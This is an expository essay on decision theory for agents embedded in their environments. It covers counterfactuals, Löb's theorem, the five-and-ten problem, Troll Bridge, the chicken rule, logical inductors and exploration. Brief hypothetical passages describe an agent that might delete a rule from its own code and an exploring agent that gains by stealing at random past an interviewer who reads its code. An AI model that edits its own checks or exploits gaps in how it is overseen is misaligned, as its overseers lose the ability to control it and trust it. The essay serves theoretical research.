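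Defenders of functional decision theory often argue that its followers do better. Schwarz thinks this depends on what we compare. Once someone is facing a blackmailer, or can see the million in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, causal theorists do better. Functional theorists may do better over a lifetime because they get into better situations, but they would do worse in a world where they were punished for following the theory. In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So if he follows the theory, he has children and a much worse life than a causal theorist would have in his place.

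Schwarz proposes changing what agents care about instead of how they choose. If each player in the copy dilemma valued the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 6 when the copy cooperates and 5 when it defects, compared with 5 and 2 for defecting. Cooperation would then dominate, so causal theory would recommend it. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer would refuse to pay. This offers a way to design cooperative agents, but it doesn't settle what a selfish agent should do against its copy. It also doesn't lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks almost never arises in practice.

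### What the agent controls

Soares and Levinstein argue that an agent is free to cooperate or defect, so it controls the output of its algorithm. They conclude that it also controls the output of its copy, which runs the same algorithm. A causal theorist will object to this last step because the two players share a *type* of procedure, but each act comes from a separate physical process. The agent controls its own process and has no causal effect on the copy's.

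The functional theorist can answer that the causal theorist's own supposition is odd, because in it the agent defects while everything upstream, including its procedure, stays the same. An agent that always follows its procedure never does this. But causal theorists need not believe that such an override ever occurs. They can use it, as Lewis uses small miracles, only to work out what depends on the act.

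They can also ask why the functional theorist varies the procedure but not whatever caused the agent to have it, such as its genes or its programmer. The copy shares that cause too, and if the agent should vary one shared cause of its act, it isn't obvious why it shouldn't vary the others. The best answer seems to be that deliberating consists in running the procedure, so the procedure's output responds to the agent's reasons in a way that the agent's genes do not. Schwarz suggests a related supposition, that one is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. There could be such agents, so this supposition describes a possible world and avoids a mathematical falsehood.

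But a causal theorist can agree that an agent's control lies in its deliberation and still defect. The copy's deliberation responds to the same reasons, but it is a separate process that would have gone the same way if the agent had never begun to deliberate.

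## Agents that can prove what they will do

Under functional decision theory, an agent supposes that its decision procedure gives an output that it doesn't actually give. If the procedure is a program, this supposition contradicts mathematics, because the program's code and inputs determine its output just as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of 12 and 13. One of Lewis's small miracles could make a machine malfunction, but it couldn't change what a given program outputs for given inputs. An agent that knows its own source code may therefore be able to prove that it will take one option and that the others are impossible.

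### No world where the program chooses differently

Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Its code outputs "take $5". The other option is the proposition that the same code outputs "take $10", which is true in no possible world.

None of the cells in Lewis's formula contains a world where the agent takes $10, and Popper functions can't help when an option is impossible, as the Faulty Signal Problem showed. Imaging has to move every world's credence to a world where the agent takes $10, but no such world exists.

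Gibbard and Harper's formula does give an answer if we read its conditionals as Lewis did. On his theory, every conditional about an impossible option is trivially true, because there is no world where the agent takes the option and the outcome fails to follow. If the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10, the program has a credence of 1 in each of the three conditionals, and

U(take $10) = 1 × $0 + 1 × $5 + 1 × $10 = $15.

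The weights sum to 3. For a program that outputs "take $10", the same calculation gives the $5 bill a value of $15. The formula always assigns the higher value to the bill that the program does not take.

We could instead define the option as a physical movement. A hardware fault might make the machine pick up the $10 bill whatever its program outputs, so there are possible worlds where it does, but they are the wrong worlds for judging the option. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of their environment, describes an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do other harmful things. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent, and it may keep going left for that reason alone.

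A causal graph with an arrow from the bill to the payoff would avoid the problem, because using the do-operator to set the bill to $10 would make the payoff $10. But someone has to draw the graph, and the agents in these problems have only their own source code and that of their environment, from which they must work out what depends on their choice.

Knowing all of mathematics can even make it impossible to choose the best option. Standard Bayesian theory assigns a credence of 1 to every mathematical truth. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payoff in this very problem, and 0 if it doesn't, so whichever option the program takes, the other would have paid more. No agent can therefore both know what its program does and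 take the better option. An agent that knows its own output also can't settle on an intermediate credence about what it will do, as the man in Death in Damascus could about where he would go.

### The five-and-ten problem

Most real programs don't know all of mathematics, but a program can still go wrong by proving things about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and receives that amount. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise.

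This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, the agent takes $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove that *if* it has a proof of P, then P is true. Löb showed that it can then prove P. In symbols, with □ for "there is a proof that",

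□(□P → P) → □P.

According to Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if I have a proof of P, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. It follows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it is consistent. Consistency means having no proof that 0 = 1, which amounts to "if I have a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

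1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds it. The payoff for taking $5 is the higher one, so the agent takes $5.
3. The environment then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

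The agent's formal system can carry out this argument, because it concerns only what two known programs do. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no logical error and its conclusion is true. They admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent acts on a proof only if it favours the $5 bill. An agent that accepted any proof and looked for short ones first would take the $10, because the non-spurious proof is short. But this defence isn't reliable. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that if the environment has to do a long calculation before paying the $10, the non-spurious proof becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it can ignore the part of the environment's code that the agent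 never triggers.

The argument also requires the agent to know enough about the order in which it searches for proofs, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) stresses in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Without that knowledge, the agent couldn't rule out finding a different proof first, so it couldn't go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it and acts on it" in step 2.

Löb's theorem also causes problems outside arithmetic, in standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics assume that agents accept the consequences of what they accept, and that they know what they know or believe. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), these assumptions lead to contradictions once the agent can form sentences about its own attitudes. For knowledge, this happens because whatever an agent knows is true, so "if I know P, then P" holds for every P, and Löb's theorem then implies every P. The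 paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this and make it safer for an agent to reason about itself, but the agent would still need a way to work out what would have happened if it had chosen a different option.

### Impossible worlds

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the five-and-ten problem on using the logical "if" instead of the counterfactual one, which seems right. "If the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is true in logic only because the agent doesn't take $10, whatever the bill is worth. But Lewis's counterfactual "if" is no better here, because it makes every such conditional true.

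One response is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world is a description that contradicts itself, though detecting the contradiction may take a long calculation. If we don't require these worlds to contain every logical consequence of what is true at them, "the program takes $10" can be true at one without everything else being true there too. Imaging can then move credence to a world where the program takes $10 and gets $10.

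Imaging can now move the credence to an impossible world, but the agent still has to know which one is nearest. In one, the program takes $10 and gets $10, and in another it takes $10 and gets nothing. Each preserves a statement that is true in the actual world: "if the program takes $10, it gets $10" in the first, and "if the program takes $10, it gets nothing" in the second. We want to say that the first statement describes how the environment works and the second is true by accident, but a ranking by similarity won't reflect this difference unless someone builds it in. This problem is worse than the one with Lewis's small miracles, where the laws of nature at least limited what would follow from the change.

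Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of such suppositions, which they call counterpossibles. They discuss one approach based on graphs and another based on proof search, which might let the agent find the dependences by itself.

Proof length could provide a ranking. Roughly, a consequence counts as genuine if it is much easier to prove from the supposition than the supposition is to refute. A short proof from the environment's code shows that the $10 bill pays $10, while proving that the agent won't take it might require a long analysis of the agent. But Slepnev's example shows that the proof of a genuine consequence can be longer than the proof of a spurious one. Replying to a similar suggestion, he added that someone could tamper with the formal system to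 make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a consequence that meets the test but intuitively isn't what would happen. In that example, one action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise, while the alternative always pays 5.

### Playing chicken

If spurious proofs come from an agent's ability to prove what it won't do, we could take that ability away. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) presents a way to do this, called playing chicken with the universe, and credits it partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some option. If so, it takes that option immediately. This is the counterpart in code of the philosopher's advice against being certain of one's own choice.

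If the system proves only truths, the rule never applies, because any proof that the agent won't take an option would make the agent take it. Slepnev used this to show that his agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's program. From the environment's code alone, the system can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it could also prove that taking one box yields $42, the contradiction between the two one-box results would let it prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, so a system that proves only truths can't prove the $42 result. The same reasoning leads the agent to take the $10 bill.

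Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given statement has a proof. The formal system therefore can't prove what the agent will do, even though the environment is deterministic. Benson-Tilsen, whose agents have the same oracle, shows that for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, something like playing chicken is the only strategy that guarantees the best result. These agents test the possible payoffs of each option in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. The safe order starts with the highest possible payoff. If an agent using this order could prove that it won't take an option, it could prove any payoff for that option, so it would record the highest one.

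Benson-Tilsen doesn't find this wholly satisfying. The agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and might delete the rule from its own code if it could. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. An agent that immediately took any option with zero probability might only ensure that each option had an infinitesimal probability.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, for agents that play chicken. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a safe path through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent.

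The agent takes whichever option has the highest payoff it can prove. It can prove that not crossing is worth 0, so it takes the stream unless it can prove that crossing is worth more. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing leads to a better payoff. The two payoffs contradict each other, so arithmetic would prove that the agent doesn't cross. But arithmetic would also prove that it does, because each step of its program can be checked. Arithmetic would therefore be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. The agent can prove this implication itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it takes the stream.

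Demski finds it odd that this agent becomes certain that crossing the bridge would be a disaster, as if its crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't criticise it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. He compares the agent, which refuses to cross because crossing would indicate that its own logic is broken, to an evidential theorist who gives up a harmless cigarette because smoking indicates a bad gene.

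The mistake is more obvious in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose its probabilities are consistent with everything provable. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If there were a proof that crossing leads to −10, the expected value of crossing would be −10. The agent would then cross only because of the chicken rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge if it crossed. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

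The agent never compares the risk with the reward. If an explosion had a utility of only -0.000001 and the agent thought it had a 99% chance of crossing safely, crossing would have an expected utility of about 9.9, but the agent would still refuse to cross because of the same argument.

A commenter on Demski's post found the reasoning sane, since an agent that proved it was safe to cross would have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that they must have gone mad to make it and will play badly from then on. They need to know what the move leads to before they can judge whether it is mad. Otherwise they might avoid a good move just because it would seem mad, even though their avoiding it is the only reason it seems that way.

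Changing the agent's default doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can adapt to it. Ranking consequences by proof length, the approach the example was originally aimed at, doesn't solve it either. Demski calls this a catch-22 because agents that reason by proof need the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid the five-and-ten problem, but the rule exposes them to the troll.

### Betting on mathematics and exploring at random

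Another approach is to give up certainty about mathematics. A realistic agent can't compute the 10^100th binary digit of π, so it should presumably prefer a sure payoff of 0.6 to a payoff equal to that digit. To reach that preference, it needs credences in claims it can't prove or refute.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that produces such credences. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Programs that bet badly lose their money and so their influence on prices. An agent could use these prices to estimate the payoff of each option conditional on taking it.

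*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) shows that such an agent can still take the $5 bill forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. It bets accurately on what the agent will get if the agent takes $5, and it bets that the agent will get less by taking $10. The agent relies on the resulting prices and takes $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about taking $5 are accurate and its bets about taking $10 are void, so it can do the same next time.

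The agent must sometimes take the $10 bill to show that the trader's bets are bad. Under *epsilon-exploration*, it takes a random option with a small probability, epsilon. The trader then loses money whenever the agent happens to take $10, and the agent learns to take $10 almost all the time. The agent has to actually take the $10, not just believe it might, because the bets are void otherwise.

Exploration can be dangerous if one of the options is disastrous. It also shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and won't hire a thief, but might overlook a rare random theft. The agent could therefore gain every time it steals at random, even though it wouldn't be hired if its policy were to steal.

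The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows only as much as the agent. Garrabrant's agent gets a reward for taking the $10 bill and a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 bill. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes at random. Taking $10 therefore always looks better, and the agent learns to take it and misses the larger reward. Exploration works like an intervention that cuts the causal arrow into the act. This result might satisfy a causal theorist, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped the agent would learn to take one box.

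The troll can also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, which Demski counts as another dumb reason for crossing. An exploring agent that reasons about proofs can then make much the same argument as before. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time and then stop when it discovers the argument.

### Learning from the options it takes

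Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what untaken options would have paid. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory imposes two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
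- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 only if the agent's program doesn't take it. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises 1/2. Since that payoff is always 1/2, as promised, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent must estimate that it will earn at least 1/2, and since it can't overestimate forever, it must earn at least 1/2 on average. The gamble pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the sure payoff almost every time, and it can do so without knowing what the gamble would have paid.

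The same reasoning solves a repeated five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and predicts a $10 reward is always right, so the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time. If the bridge explodes only when arithmetic is inconsistent, the agent also learns to cross it, provided arithmetic is consistent. The agent gives no special weight to a Löbian proof that crossing is a disaster, because it judges hypotheses by their results.

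A troll could still defeat the agent by blowing up the bridge every time it crossed as a test. Demski discusses a similar troll targeting agents that learn only from rewards. He doesn't think these agents are reasoning badly, because crossing goes wrong every time they try it.

This approach agrees with evidential decision theory, and its agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on many other outcomes, including ones close to mutual defection. The guarantees hold only in the limit, so the theory offers no guidance on a decision that an agent faces only once. It also leaves open the question that dependency hypotheses and imaging were meant to answer. An agent knows how well each recommendation has done when followed, but not what would have happened if it had followed that recommendation on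 other occasions.

### Options the agent hasn't ruled out

Perhaps an agent doesn't need impossible worlds. While it is deliberating, it hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so every option is still possible as far as it knows. It could apply Lewis's methods to the worlds it hasn't ruled out, even though a more powerful reasoner could rule out all but one option. This would satisfy Levi's weak thesis, which requires only that a deliberating agent regard each of its options as a serious possibility.

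This explains how ordinary agents can deliberate under determinism without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't prevent the proof in the five-and-ten problem. When the agent finds the proof that taking $10 yields nothing, it needn't have already proved that it won't take $10, so the option is still open as far as it knows. But the agent is wrong about what would follow from taking it.

Troll Bridge is a clearer test, because the chicken rule guarantees that the agent never rules out crossing. The second agent gives crossing a positive probability, so its conditional probabilities are well defined. But it is certain that the troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses, because this happens in every world that fits what the agent has proved and where it crosses. Conditioning and imaging on crossing both give −10, because only those worlds can receive any probability. Lewis's formula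 also gives −10 in every cell where it is defined.

A better version of the reply would restrict the information the agent may use as well as the options it considers. The agent could work out each option's payoff from the environment's code alone, without looking at how it chooses. It would then value the $10 bill at $10. In the simplest version of Troll Bridge, an agent that is 99% confident that arithmetic is consistent would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and would cross.

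Demski later argued in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that it is a mistake to look for one objectively correct set of counterfactuals. He compared this to trying to discover the axioms of probability by asking which beliefs are objectively correct. MIRI (2021), his employer at the time, reported that he considered the problem "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics, and linked to Alex Mennen's critique of one of his core arguments. Even if Demski is right, an agent in the five-and-ten problem needs some standard for rejecting the belief that the $10 bill is worth nothing, because if it keeps taking the $5, it will never observe anything that contradicts that belief.

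Using only the environment's code would provide such a standard if that code had a clearly marked gap for the agent's choice. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty is in finding the gap. People find the five-and-ten problem easy because they look at it from outside, where they can swap one agent for another and see what each would earn. Benson-Tilsen notes that his agents could do the same by evaluating other programs instead of themselves, but he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, or a troll that examines the agent's reasons for crossing, then the agent's own code is part of the environment's code, and the agent has to decide which parts of that code to hold fixed before it can calculate anything.
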